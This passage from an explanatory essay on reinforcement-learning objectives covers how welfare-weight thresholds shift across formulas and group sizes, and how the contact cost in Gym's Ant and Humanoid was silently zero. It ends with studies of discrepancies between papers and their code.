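Like the breakpoints for the three plans, these thresholds come from comparing a loss with a gain. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the other agent's by 3, so the threshold is 2/3. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 4, so the threshold is 1/4.

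The middle range disappears if neither the cost nor the gain depends on what the other agent does. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always earns 1 extra and cooperating always gives the other agent 3, so the only threshold is 1/3.

Two agents with weights in the middle range won't settle on mutual cooperation, because each would rather defect against a cooperator. If neither randomises, then in the only stable outcomes one agent cooperates and gets a payoff of 0 while the other defects and gets 5. Their total is 5, compared with 2 for two selfish agents.

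### The same weight in different formulas

Some designers write the objective as a blend instead:

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other agent's payoff

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so a blended weight of w has the same effect as an added weight of w/(1 − w). The thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 for an added weight become 0.2 and 0.4 for a blended weight. A weight of 0.5 falls in the middle range when added, but makes cooperation dominant when blended.

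In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) compare four formulas from earlier work and prove how to convert a threshold from one to another. Some of the formulas use the total payoff of all the agents, including the agent's own. The table applies their conversions to this game.

| Objective | Defection stops being dominant | Cooperation becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Own + w × other | 0.25 | 0.67 |
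| (1 − w) × own + w × other | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Own + w × total | 0.33 | 2 |
| (1 − w) × own + w × average of both | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A weight of 0.3 can change the agent's choice under the top two formulas and is dead under the other two.

The weight a designer needs also depends on whether cooperation has to be possible or guaranteed. Apt and Schäfer look for the smallest weight on the group's total reward that makes the group's best outcome stable, meaning that no agent gains by changing its move alone. Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be each agent's best move whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation is already stable for selfish agents, but so is mutual defection. Apt and Schäfer's weight is therefore 0, whereas in the version Willis and colleagues analyse, each player has to give away at least a third of its reward.

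### Sum or mean

With more than two agents, the program has to combine the others' payoffs into one number. Suppose four players can each contribute to a shared fund, and every unit contributed pays 0.4 to each player. A player who contributes one unit gets 0.4 back, a net loss of 0.6. The other three gain 1.2 in total, or 0.4 on average.

If the welfare term is the sum of the others' payoffs, contributing raises the agent's objective when 1.2w exceeds 0.6, so the threshold is w = 0.5. If the term is their mean, the condition is that 0.4w exceeds 0.6, and the threshold is w = 1.5, because taking the mean divides the effective weight on each other player by three. A weight of 0.6 therefore makes the agent contribute under the sum but has no effect under the mean. Readers of a paper that reports only "a weight of 0.6 on others' welfare" cannot tell which version the program used.

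*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) mixes an agent's own reward with its team's reward and a system reward, which is the mean over all agents, including the agent itself. If the designer of the four-player game added that mean to the agent's own payoff, the threshold would be 4.

The gap between sum and mean also changes with the size of the group.

| Players | Paid to each player per unit | Threshold with the sum | Threshold with the mean |
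|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 4 |

If the term uses the mean of the other players' welfare, the threshold stays constant as players are added, provided each new player benefits as much as the existing ones. If the players instead share a fixed return of 1.6 per unit, the threshold for the mean keeps rising as their number grows, while the threshold for the sum never exceeds 0.625.

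A mean also shrinks when it includes agents that the choice doesn't affect. If the designer of the three-plan agent averaged lost minutes over ten agents and only one of them lost any time, the price of that agent's time would drop from 10 cents a minute to 1 cent. Willis and colleagues describe a related problem for three players in a ring, where each player's cooperation helps only one neighbour. The players can keep at most 3/5 of their own rewards if they share equally with everyone, but 3/4 if each shares only with the player whose move affects it.

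### Inequity aversion in learning agents

Researchers often study welfare terms in two simulated games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back in any area that the agents strip bare. These games are too complicated for researchers to calculate thresholds by hand, so they train agents with different terms and compare the results.

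Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents with an objective that penalises inequality:

U = own reward − α × (average shortfall behind others) − β × (average lead over others)

The α term is compared to envy and the β term to guilt. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the guilt term reduces the score for defecting against a cooperator to 5 − 5β, so cooperating is better when β exceeds 0.4. The term never makes cooperating with a defector worthwhile, because mutual defection involves no inequality and its score is not reduced. An agent with β above 0.4 therefore copies the other agent's move, whereas an agent with a welfare weight in the middle range cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators.

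In that game, a β of 0.05 would have no effect. The same β can have an effect in Cleanup because the program compares running totals of reward that fade over time, so each apple counts at many steps. If the totals fade by 5% per step, one apple contributes 20 in total, summed over steps. Ignoring discounting, a β of 0.05 then subtracts 0.05 × 20 = 1, the apple's full value, from the reward of an agent that stays ahead of all the others.

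In Cleanup, the guilt term produced a large collective reward, with two of the five agents doing most of the cleaning. The envy term didn't help. In Harvest, the guilt term helped only slightly, but a single agent with the envy term was enough to protect the apples. Agents could give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50, and the agent with the envy term fined those that took too many apples, but the fines used up much of the extra reward.

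The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest.

### Social value orientation

Social value orientation is a measure from psychology of how people divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as a target angle:

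U = own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

The actual angle is the arctangent of the others' mean reward divided by the agent's own. A target of 0° means all the reward should go to the agent, 45° means an equal split, and 90° means all of it should go to the others. The formula doesn't specify a unit for the angle. With w = 0.1, the penalty for missing the target by 45° is 4.5 per step if the program uses degrees, but only about 0.08 if it uses radians.

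They trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. The weight was 0.2 in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest, and 0.1 in Cleanup. The table shows the average total reward per group.

| Target angles | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

In Cleanup, a designer who tested only the 45° target might conclude that the term did almost nothing. The term may have had little effect at this target because the angle measures only how the agents split the reward, not the total. A group whose agents collect one apple each meets a 45° target as well as a group whose agents collect 100 each. McKee and colleagues also chose the weights by testing agents with 90° targets, so the 45° agents might have done better with another weight.

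When every agent had a 90° target, a few agents collected most of the apples while the rest worked for them. This resembled the unequal outcomes in the middle range of the prisoner's dilemma. In Cleanup, the mixed populations earned more and shared their earnings much more evenly.

### How much reward agents have to share

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for the threshold directly in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. Each agent kept a share s of its reward and split the rest equally among the others. They first trained agents to be selfish, then lowered s in stages and continued training. The self-interest level is the highest s at which the group's total reward isn't significantly worse than the best they measured.

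In one version of Harvest, seven agents earned an average total reward of 295 when each counted its own reward three times as much as any other agent's. When the ratio fell to 5:2, the total rose to 540, and giving others' rewards more weight didn't raise it further. If the weight applies to the sum of the other six agents' rewards, the threshold lies between 0.33 and 0.4. If it applies to their mean, the threshold lies between 2 and 2.4.

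The change in Clean Up was more gradual. The total was 3,646 at a ratio of 3:1, 4,173 at 5:2 and 4,613 at 2:1. Willis and colleagues place the self-interest level at 2:1, using a significance cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the level would have been 5:2, because the p-value there was 0.06.

The effect of a weight also depends on what the agents learned before. Agents that had previously only played alone learned to cooperate in both games even when they shared slightly less than the threshold. A weight too small to make selfish agents cooperate may therefore be enough to keep agents from becoming selfish.

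In a third game, about collecting mushrooms, sharing rewards didn't help. The mushrooms that benefited everyone were already the best choice for a selfish agent, because eating them made more of the same kind grow.

### Language models with social preferences

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes language models using a utility function with explicit weights on falling behind, getting ahead, and a "Kantian" concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. When it estimates such weights from a model's choices, it treats the choices as partly random, with better options more likely.

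When an agent chooses partly at random, a welfare term can change its behaviour even if the term's weight is below the threshold. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma faces a cooperator and chooses each move with probability proportional to e raised to its score. Without a welfare term, it cooperates about 12% of the time. A weight of 0.2, which would not change an exact maximiser's choice, raises this to about 20%.

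A weight is also hard to infer from behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that choices in games also depend on what an agent believes about the others. An agent with a weight of 0.5 on the other agent's welfare defects if it expects cooperation, so one defection doesn't show that its weight is zero. The paper fits a utility function together with a model of imperfect decisions and compares the estimates across three games.

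A designer can also describe the preferences in a prompt. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave eight language models people's answers to six tasks about dividing points, along with the resulting orientation angle. The models then had to act on those preferences, or predict what such a person would do, in a game where two players alternate between turns. On each turn, a player can pass or stop the game, taking 75% of a growing pot and leaving 25% for the other player. If nobody stops within six turns, both players get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other.

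For an exact maximiser that expects the other player to stop next, passing is worthwhile on the first turn if the welfare weight w is above 0.2. This threshold rises each turn and reaches about 0.69 on the fifth. On the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, stopping gives both players more, so the welfare term doesn't change the agent's choice at any positive weight.

The language models broadly followed this pattern. On every turn except that last one, more prosocial profiles made them less likely to stop, and they generally became more likely to stop as the game went on. The profiles also reduced the average gap between the models' stopping rates and people's by 25% in the version that ends with nothing and by 36% in the other. But in the version that ends with nothing, only two of the eight models came closer to human behaviour than an agent that stopped at random half the time.

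When Saponara and colleagues gave the models no profile, rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the options shifted the models' own angles. Those angles also didn't predict how the models played.

The angle is also a coarse measure of a welfare weight. A person who exactly maximised own points + w × the other's points would score 8° in the six tasks at any positive w up to about 0.36, and 37° at any w between 0.5 and about 0.92. These are two of the three most common scores in the human sample. Each range contains one of the prisoner's dilemma thresholds, 1/4 and 2/3, so two people with the same angle could play that game differently.

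### Knock-outs when other agents adapt

A knock-out in one agent can be misleading because the other agents may change their behaviour in response. Suppose agents A and B both have a welfare weight of 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and have settled into A cooperating and B defecting, for a total payoff of 5.

| Knock-out | Result | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A's term, with B's policy frozen | Both defect | 2 |
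| A's term, with B free to adapt | A defects, B cooperates | 5 |
| B's term | A cooperates, B defects | 5 |
| Both terms | Both defect | 2 |

With B frozen, A's term seems to add 3 points to the pair's total. If B can adapt when A's term is removed, the two agents swap roles and the total stays the same. Removing only B's term changes nothing, because B was already defecting. A designer who let the agents adapt and looked only at totals might conclude that neither term was needed, even though removing both lowers the total by 3 points. Terms within a single agent's objective can hide each other's effects in a similar way, but here the terms belong to different agents.

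A frozen test can also make a useful term look harmful. Suppose a designer removes the envy term from the one Harvest agent that fines others, and freezes the rest of the group. The fines stop, but the other agents keep the restraint they have learned, so the group's reward goes up. If the others kept learning, they would probably start taking too many apples again, as they did when no agent had the term.

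Testing a term in only one agent can also understate what it does for a group. Hughes and colleagues found that the guilt term worked in Cleanup only when most of the agents had it, because selfish agents could exploit those that did. A test that gave the term to one agent in five would therefore be weak evidence of its effect when all five have it.

Designers can separate these effects by first testing the agent against partners with fixed behaviour, including some that always cooperate and some that always defect, and then letting the whole group retrain and comparing the results. The agent defects against a constant cooperator with or without a welfare term weighted at 0.5, so only the tests against a constant defector show that the term changes what the agent does.

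*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar design to study whether language models respond to other agents or mostly follow fixed habits. It places one model with five scripted partners, and also forms groups of six from two models, with one to five agents running each. If the partners in such a group don't respond to each other, freezing them should make little difference to the result of a knock-out.

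## What happened when a documented reward term was always zero?

For several years, the documentation for two standard reinforcement learning tests, Ant and Humanoid, listed a penalty that was never applied to many agents. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot and Humanoid a simulated two-legged one, and in both tests the agent has to move forward as fast as it can. The tests belong to Gym, OpenAI's library of training environments, and to its successor Gymnasium, which the Farama Foundation maintains. A physics engine called MuJoCo simulates the robots' movement and their contact with the ground. The Farama Foundation says that hundreds, if not thousands, of academic papers use its MuJoCo robots.

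### The documented reward

Both robots have the same four-term reward at each time step:

reward = healthy reward + forward reward − control cost − contact cost

The healthy reward is a fixed payment for staying upright, and the forward reward is proportional to speed. The control cost penalises large motor torques. The contact cost penalises large external forces on the body, such as those from slamming a leg into the ground. Farama Foundation's *Ant* and Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* give these default values:

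| | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy reward per step | 1 | 5 |
| Weight on forward speed | 1 | 1.25 |
| Weight on control cost | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weight on contact cost | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |

The program calculates Ant's contact cost by clipping each force reading to between −1 and 1, squaring the readings, adding them up and multiplying the sum by a weight of 0.0005. The current version has 78 readings, six for each of 13 body parts, so the cost can't exceed 0.0005 × 78 = 0.039 per step. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, the maximum is 39, compared with a reward of 1,000 for staying upright. Because of the clipping, a reading of 1,000 adds no more to the cost than a reading of 1, so even a working contact cost barely distinguishes a hard landing from a very hard one.

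For Humanoid, the documentation is ambiguous about how large the penalty can get. The formula caps the sum of squared forces at 10 and then multiplies by the weight, so the penalty could never exceed 0.000005 per step and would have practically no effect. The table of settings instead applies the cap to the penalty itself, which could then reach 10, two million times the other limit and twice the reward for staying upright.

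### How the penalty disappeared

In 2019, a user filed the bug report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*. An agent in those versions of Ant observed 111 numbers at each step. The last 84 were contact forces, and they were always zero even though the robot was standing on the ground. A commenter found the same in Humanoid and pointed out that the rewards therefore differed between MuJoCo 2.0 and earlier versions. From version 2.0, MuJoCo by default skipped the calculation that fills in these forces. Gym still computed a reward term from the sum of their squares, so that term was always zero.

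A maintainer suggested staying with the older MuJoCo because there was no compelling reason to upgrade, but some users didn't want to lose MuJoCo's updates. In a second report, *[Question] Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, a maintainer closed the discussion, and a user called anyboby objected that the forces were part of the reward as well as the observations.

The problem was still there in February 2022, when JamesKCS (2022) reported in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* that every contact force was zero over ten million random steps. With MuJoCo 1.5, the same program recorded non-zero values in 54 of the 84 entries. JamesKCS argued that downgrading was not a proper fix because the installation instructions told users to install MuJoCo 2.1.

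Later in 2022, Gym's developers released version 4 of the robot environments, which used a newer connection to MuJoCo. The release notes for Gym *0.24.0* describe a contact parameter in Ant that version 3 had not applied and that users could now turn on. It was off by default, so the default reward in the Farama Foundation's documentation for Ant-v4 has no contact cost.

Humanoid-v4 had no such switch, and its contact cost never affected the reward. The current documentation attributes this to a bug that made the cost always zero, but the version history on the same page lists the cost and its settings as removed in version 4.

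Version 5 restored the cost for both robots. It arrived with Gymnasium 1.0.0, which had its first test release in February 2024, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2024). The announcement describes the contact cost as "previously always 0", which is right for Humanoid-v4 but too broad for the whole history:

| Version | Contact cost in Ant | Contact cost in Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
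| 2 and 3, with MuJoCo before 2.0 | Counted | Counted |
| 2 and 3, with MuJoCo 2.0 or later | Always zero | Always zero |
| 4 | Left out unless the user turned it on | Always zero |
| 5 | Counted | Counted |

For versions 2 and 3, the documentation bases the cutoff on version 2.0 of mujoco-py, the software that connected Gym to MuJoCo, while the 2019 report refers to MuJoCo itself.

### Why it was hard to notice

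The missing penalty caused no error message, and agents still learned to run because the other three terms were enough to define the task. In Ant, the penalty was also too small to stand out in the score. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, which documents a reimplementation of these environments, lists a reward threshold of 6,000 for Ant. Even at its maximum, the contact cost would subtract less than 1% of that in an episode.

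Even larger faults often don't show up in learning curves. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) deliberately corrupted the observations, actions, rewards and episode endings passed between four other simulated tasks and the training program. They then checked whether each agent's score had improved by a required amount. This check detected the fault in at most one run in ten when up to 10% of the values were affected, and in only 33% to 48% of runs when every value was affected.

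Gou and Lu had far more success when they recorded every step on each side of the connection and compared the two records. This exposed every fault they introduced in the three tasks where they tried it. But it would have missed the zero contact cost, because that fault was inside the environment and both records would have contained the same wrong reward.

Someone who printed the reward terms separately had a better chance of noticing that one was always zero. The method in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) learns about each term separately, so it needs their individual values. The paper cites the original bug report and drops the contact cost from Ant-v3 and Humanoid-v3.

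Even the logged terms were not always reliable. In Ant before version 5, the entry for the control cost sometimes held the contact cost instead. The control cost can reach 4 per step and the contact cost only 0.039, so the log could show a very low control cost even when the robot was using its motors heavily.

Version 5 also corrected a control-cost entry that left out its weight. With a weight of 0.1, such an entry is ten times the amount subtracted from the agent's reward. The announcement lists this correction, but the version histories of Ant and Humanoid don't, so it probably applied to another robot.

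Removing the term and comparing the rewards would have been a more dependable check than the logs. In Ant-v3 with MuJoCo 2.0, setting the contact weight to zero doesn't change any reward. Ant-v2 had no setting for this weight, so its users would have had to edit the code to run the test.

### Does restoring the penalty make agents worse?

The release notes for version 4 report that turning on the contact parameter in Ant led to "significantly worse performance", and Gym's documentation repeated the warning. But a contributor, Andreas Kallinteris, pointed out that the experiment behind it was flawed because the two sets of runs had used different reward functions. His discussion survives in Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*.

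The switch in Ant-v4 both adds 84 force readings to the agent's observations and subtracts the contact cost from the reward. If two ants move identically, the one with the switch on can score up to 39 points less per episode. A larger drop would mean that the agent had learned to behave differently, but the experiment couldn't show whether the extra readings or the penalty caused the change.

A maintainer, rodrigodelazcano, accepted the criticism in December 2022. He withdrew the explanation that the extra observations had hurt performance and promised to rerun the experiment. A fair test would train four groups of agents, with and without the readings and with and without the penalty, and score them all by the same formula.

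Neither the release notes for version 4 nor the announcement of version 5 quantifies the effect of restoring the cost. The announcement mentions 5–7% faster training, but that comes from removing observations that were always zero.

Comparing scores from versions 4 and 5 can't isolate the effect either, because version 5 also changed the healthy reward. Earlier versions gave this reward at every step, even when the robot was unhealthy, for instance because it had fallen. By default, an episode ends when the robot becomes unhealthy, so the mistake added one extra reward per fall, 1 point in Ant and 5 in Humanoid. The Farama Foundation reports that agents learn faster with the correction.

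### A note in the documentation or a new version

Kallinteris and the maintainers also discussed how to tell users about the difference. The maintainer rodrigodelazcano said that users could already get the old reward in version 4 by turning on the contact forces, and that agents learned successfully without them. Versions 2 and 3 remained available for reproducing earlier research. He and another maintainer, pseudo-rnd-thoughts, therefore thought a note in the documentation would make a version 5 unnecessary.

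This would have avoided another set of incompatible results. But it relied on every user reading the note, and it didn't help users of Humanoid-v4, who had no switch to turn on. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite convention, that any change to an environment's behaviour should raise its version number. A reader who sees "Ant-v5" in a paper then at least knows which default reward to look up.

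The versioning convention didn't help in 2019, because the change came from MuJoCo. "Ant-v3" could refer to a task with or without a contact cost, depending on what else was installed. Humanoid's robot model also changed slightly in Gym 0.21.0 while the environment kept its version number, and according to the documentation, training results from before and after the change aren't comparable.

### Comparisons between agents

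If two algorithms both train on Ant-v3 with MuJoCo 2.1, the contact cost is zero for both and neither agent observes the contact forces, so the comparison is fair for the task they performed. A user called tarod13 made this argument in the 2019 discussion, adding that the task might even be harder because the agent gets less information.

Another user worried that one algorithm might beat another under MuJoCo 2.0 but lose to it under MuJoCo 1.5. This could happen if, for example, the algorithm that loses under 2.0 makes better use of the force readings. The comparison under 2.0 would still be valid for the task without contact forces, but it couldn't support a claim about the documented task.

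Comparisons across simulator versions are much weaker. An agent trained on Ant-v3 with MuJoCo 1.5 received different observations and rewards than one trained with MuJoCo 2.1, and tarod13 called such comparisons pointless. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) warned readers about this and used MuJoCo 1.5 to keep its results comparable with earlier work.

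Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* gives official guidance on comparing versions. Versions 2 and 3 perform identically with the same settings, although Ant and Humanoid also need the same simulator. Results from version 4 are comparable with those from versions 2 and 3 for every robot except Ant and Humanoid. Most robots behave differently in versions 4 and 5, but a few, such as HalfCheetah, behave identically.

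### What the agent was trained to avoid

A paper can compare its agents fairly and still be wrong about what they learned to avoid. Suppose it lists all four reward terms, trains on Ant-v3 with MuJoCo 2.1, and describes the result as an agent trained to run without hard impacts. The contact cost was always zero in that set-up, so if the agent does land softly, something else must be the cause, perhaps the control cost.

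*oIRL* (2020) gives a reward for Ant that includes a contact penalty of 0.0005 times the squared force, but the formula alone doesn't show whether the penalty had any effect. If the program took its forces from Gym, the penalty was always zero on MuJoCo 2.0 but could be nonzero on MuJoCo 1.5.

Papers that define their own rewards avoid this confusion. *Momba* (2026) still uses Ant-v4 but specifies a reward made up of speed, a bonus for staying alive and a control cost. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) uses version 5 and also defines an Ant reward without a contact cost, so the version number alone doesn't show that an agent's reward included one. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a physical robot, calls the contact cost in Gymnasium's Ant "optional". That fits version 4, but in version 5 the cost applies unless the user sets its weight to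 zero.

The documentation for MO-Humanoid, the two-objective robot mentioned earlier, leaves a similar question open. According to the Farama Foundation, a weighted sum of the robot's two objectives, speed and control cost, recovers the reward of Humanoid-v5. But that reward also includes the healthy reward and the contact cost. The statement can be true only if the code adds these two terms to the listed objectives, in which case at least one objective measures more than its label suggests.

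## How often do equations and code disagree, and how can a reader tell?

A user found Ant's missing contact cost by looking at the force readings, then filed a bug report. Nobody knows how many disagreements between a paper's equation and its code go unnoticed. Three projects from 2026 have collected examples, but each counts something different, and none measures how often a published objective is wrong.

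### Discrepancies that someone reported

A paper-code discrepancy is a conflict between the method a paper describes and the method its code carries out. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) distinguishes three types. In a difference, the code does something other than what the paper describes. In a paper omission, the paper leaves out an important step that the code includes. In a code omission, the code lacks a step that the paper describes.

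Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected real cases of papers and code disagreeing from two sources. The first was GitHub, where researchers share code and users report problems. A small language model picked out 232 candidates from 10,636 of these reports, which covered 1,890 research projects, and a manual check kept 59. The second was 171 papers reporting attempts to reproduce other researchers' work. GPT-5 extracted 132 candidates from these, and a manual check kept 65. Two language models then compared all 124 cases with the original papers and code, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych settled the models' disagreements by hand, leaving 92 cases from 72 papers.

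Nearly all of these discrepancies come from computer science, so GPT-5 was also used to plant 543 small changes in the code of 204 papers, half of them from other fields. A typical change removes about three lines and adds about two. These synthetic cases help test whether a program can find discrepancies, but they don't show how often researchers introduce them.

| Type | Real cases | Synthetic cases |
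|---|---|---|
| Difference | 51 | 424 |
| Paper omission | 29 | 64 |
| Code omission | 12 | 55 |

Of the real cases where paper and code disagree, 24% concern the loss. Only discrepancies in the main algorithm are more common, at 25%. The 24% is a share of reported discrepancies, so it doesn't mean that 24% of papers have the wrong objective.

### A reversed penalty and a missing one

In one case, a quantity ξ is supposed to stay at or above zero, and the paper's loss penalises violations with the term min(ξ, 0)². The code calculates max(ξ, 0)² instead.

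| ξ | Penalty in the paper | Penalty in the code |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 |

The code ignores violations and penalises values that the rule allows. The term still affects training, so a knock-out or a weight sweep may well show an effect, which a researcher could take as evidence that the constraint works. Calculating the penalty for ξ = −2 by hand and comparing it with the program's output would reveal the mistake.

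The 24% also leaves out some discrepancies that can alter an objective. In one, the paper defines a model's confidence on a question as the share of its sampled answers that are correct. The code uses the highest correctness score instead, so a question with one right answer out of ten gets a confidence of 1, not 0.1. Baumgärtner and Gurevych class this as an evaluation discrepancy, although the program uses the number in its reward data. They class another case, about a network that takes its loss weights as an input, as an algorithm discrepancy. The paper allows these weights to scale the network's internal features by any factor, but an undocumented function in the code keeps the factor between 0 and 1, so the weights can only shrink the features.

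A term in a paper's equation can also be missing from the code. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a bioinformatics project whose paper gives a loss with two terms, one for errors on all samples and one that adds an extra penalty for errors on true positives. The released code had only the first term. When Xu and colleagues asked, the project team confirmed that they had uploaded an old version by mistake.

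In that project, the equation is probably a better record than the code of how the authors trained their model, but the reverse is true for an Ant agent trained with MuJoCo 2.0. A reader who finds a discrepancy therefore can't tell which version produced the published results without the authors' records of the run.

### Why 92 cases don't give a rate

A discrepancy enters this dataset only if someone notices and reports it, and many research projects have few users. The count also depends on how hard people look. The 72 papers average 1.3 recorded cases each. For 20 of them, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked further discrepancies suggested by three language models, and the total came to 129, or more than six per paper. Those 20 papers were already known to have at least one discrepancy, so they aren't representative of papers in general either.

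The definition excludes bugs, on the grounds that they are unrelated to how the paper describes the method. It also excludes default settings that differ from the paper's if users can select the paper's values in a configuration file or on the command line. These exclusions suit a dataset about scientific descriptions, but they leave out many of the ways a weighted objective goes wrong.

Suppose a paper gives a weight of 0.1 but the code's default is 0.001. If users can change the weight, the dataset would not count this as a discrepancy, even if the authors forgot to change it and trained every agent at 0.001. It would probably also exclude a term whose input is always zero because of a misspelt variable name or a change in a simulator. Wrong weights and dead inputs could therefore be much more common than a reader would infer from the number of loss discrepancies.

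### Looking for discrepancies that nobody reported

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, come closer to a representative sample. They randomly chose 50 papers with code from those that the machine-learning conference ICML had singled out in 2026, and kept the 36 whose experiments they could attempt. AI agents then compared the papers' statements with the code and recorded 238 contradictions. The agents separately listed 44 cases of missing code and 11 in which the paper didn't specify what the code should do.

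The objective accounts for 41 of the contradictions, spread over 22 papers. In one paper, the written objective contains a distance d, but the code squares it. The unsquared term grows at a constant rate of 1 as d increases, while the squared term grows at a rate of 2d, which is 0.2 when d is 0.1 and 6 when d is 3. If the objective has other terms, squaring makes the trade-off between distance and those terms depend on the current distance.

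Another 41 contradictions concern hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. For instance, one paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but the released code uses 0.001. The other dataset's exclusion for configurable settings would rule out many cases like this.

No human validated the 238 findings, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading them as error rates. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked models' unmatched suggestions for 20 papers by hand and found that 67% to 94% were correct, depending on the model. As a rough estimate, those rates would make 27 to 39 of the 41 findings about the objective real. But the two projects used different agents and instructions, so the true figure could lie outside this range. No one measured how much each contradiction changed the results.

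Xu and colleagues used 48 bioinformatics projects to train a classifier to detect whether a piece of code carries out what a sentence in a paper describes. They then applied it to 44 other projects from recent issues of three journals. On average, it found no matching code for 22.4% of the sentences about methods.

They consider this a conservative estimate, partly because it leaves out five projects whose code links no longer worked. But the classifier raises false alarms. It examines one function at a time, so it missed a calculation that one project wrote directly into a script. In a human check of ten projects, its classifications were right 79% of the time on average, and only half the time for one project. The true rate among the 44 projects could therefore be lower than 22.4%.

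The classifier is also poorly suited to finding a wrong sign or weight, because its training examples of inconsistency were mostly sentences paired with unrelated or merely similar functions. A function that calculates the right penalty with the wrong sign would probably look like a match.

The ten-project check is more informative about causes:

- For 55% of the inconsistent sentences, the authors had apparently considered the missing code inessential, such as scripts for training or preparing data.
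- For 27%, something went wrong during development or release, as with the outdated upload.
- For 18%, the method relied on a private server or outside software that wasn't in the released code.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest other innocent causes. One person may write the paper while another writes the code, an author may simplify a description to make it readable, or a team may change the code and forget to update the paper.

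### Asking a language model to check

A reader could give a language model the paper and the code and ask it to list any discrepancies. Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested 22 models this way. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). Both found about 60% of those from GitHub but only 36% of those from reproduction papers. Half of the discrepancies from reproduction papers are paper omissions, where the code includes a step that the paper doesn't describe. These are the hardest type to find because the paper contains no statement to compare with the code, so the model has to judge whether the undocumented step is important or just routine programming.

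Detection also got worse as the paper and code got longer. GPT-5 found 70% of the synthetic cases, but it had created those cases itself, so that figure probably overstates its ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model tested, came out in February 2026, and later models may do better.

At a detection rate of 46.7%, a clean report is weak evidence that the code matches the paper. If half of all papers had one discrepancy and the model never raised a false alarm, a clean report would lower the chance that a paper has a discrepancy only from 50% to about 35%. A reported discrepancy is more useful, because the reader can check the lines in question.

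Running the code successfully isn't much better evidence. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Auto-Research* that code written by AI can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. Wang and colleagues add that code can contradict a paper and still produce numbers close to the published ones.

### What readers get wrong

A reader who trusts the equation may credit a behaviour to a term that never ran. Suppose a paper on the three-plan agent gives a formula that penalises taking up the other agent's time, and reports that the agent chose plan B, which takes four minutes of that time, over plan A, which takes ten. B also wins without the penalty, because it costs $1.20 less than A, so the choice doesn't show that the penalty had any effect. A reader could make the same mistake with an Ant that lands softly, by crediting a contact cost that was always zero.

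A term that has no effect can also make an objective look robust. Suppose researchers try weights on minutes from 0.05 to 1, find that the agent always picks plan B, and report that the result doesn't depend on the exact weight. Under the published formula, the agent should switch to plan C once the weight passes 0.35, so the unchanging result is evidence that the program isn't applying the term. The switching point is harder to calculate for a trained agent, which makes an unchanging result much easier to mistake for robustness.

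A reader who rebuilds the agent from the equation may get a different agent from the one in the code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, note that differences between paper and code make it hard for a new implementation to match the original results. Whoever writes the new implementation may then spend weeks looking for an error in code that follows the paper correctly. Two careful teams can also end up with different agents if one follows the paper and the other runs the released code. Wang and colleagues instruct their agents to follow the paper when the two conflict, whereas someone who downloads and runs the code often doesn't know that there is a conflict.

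### Auditing the three-plan agent

Suppose the designer publishes U = 10S − 1C − 0.1H, but the program always reads H as zero. This could happen if the planner saves the other agent's time as "other_minutes", while the scoring function looks for "minutes" and uses 0 when it finds nothing. The scoring function still contains the published formula, so comparing the formulas wouldn't reveal the problem.

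The table shows what the equation and the program give for plans A, B and C, in that order.

| Weight on minutes | Scores from the equation | Choice | Scores from the code | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.0, 6.8, 5.8 | B | 7.0, 7.2, 5.8 | B |
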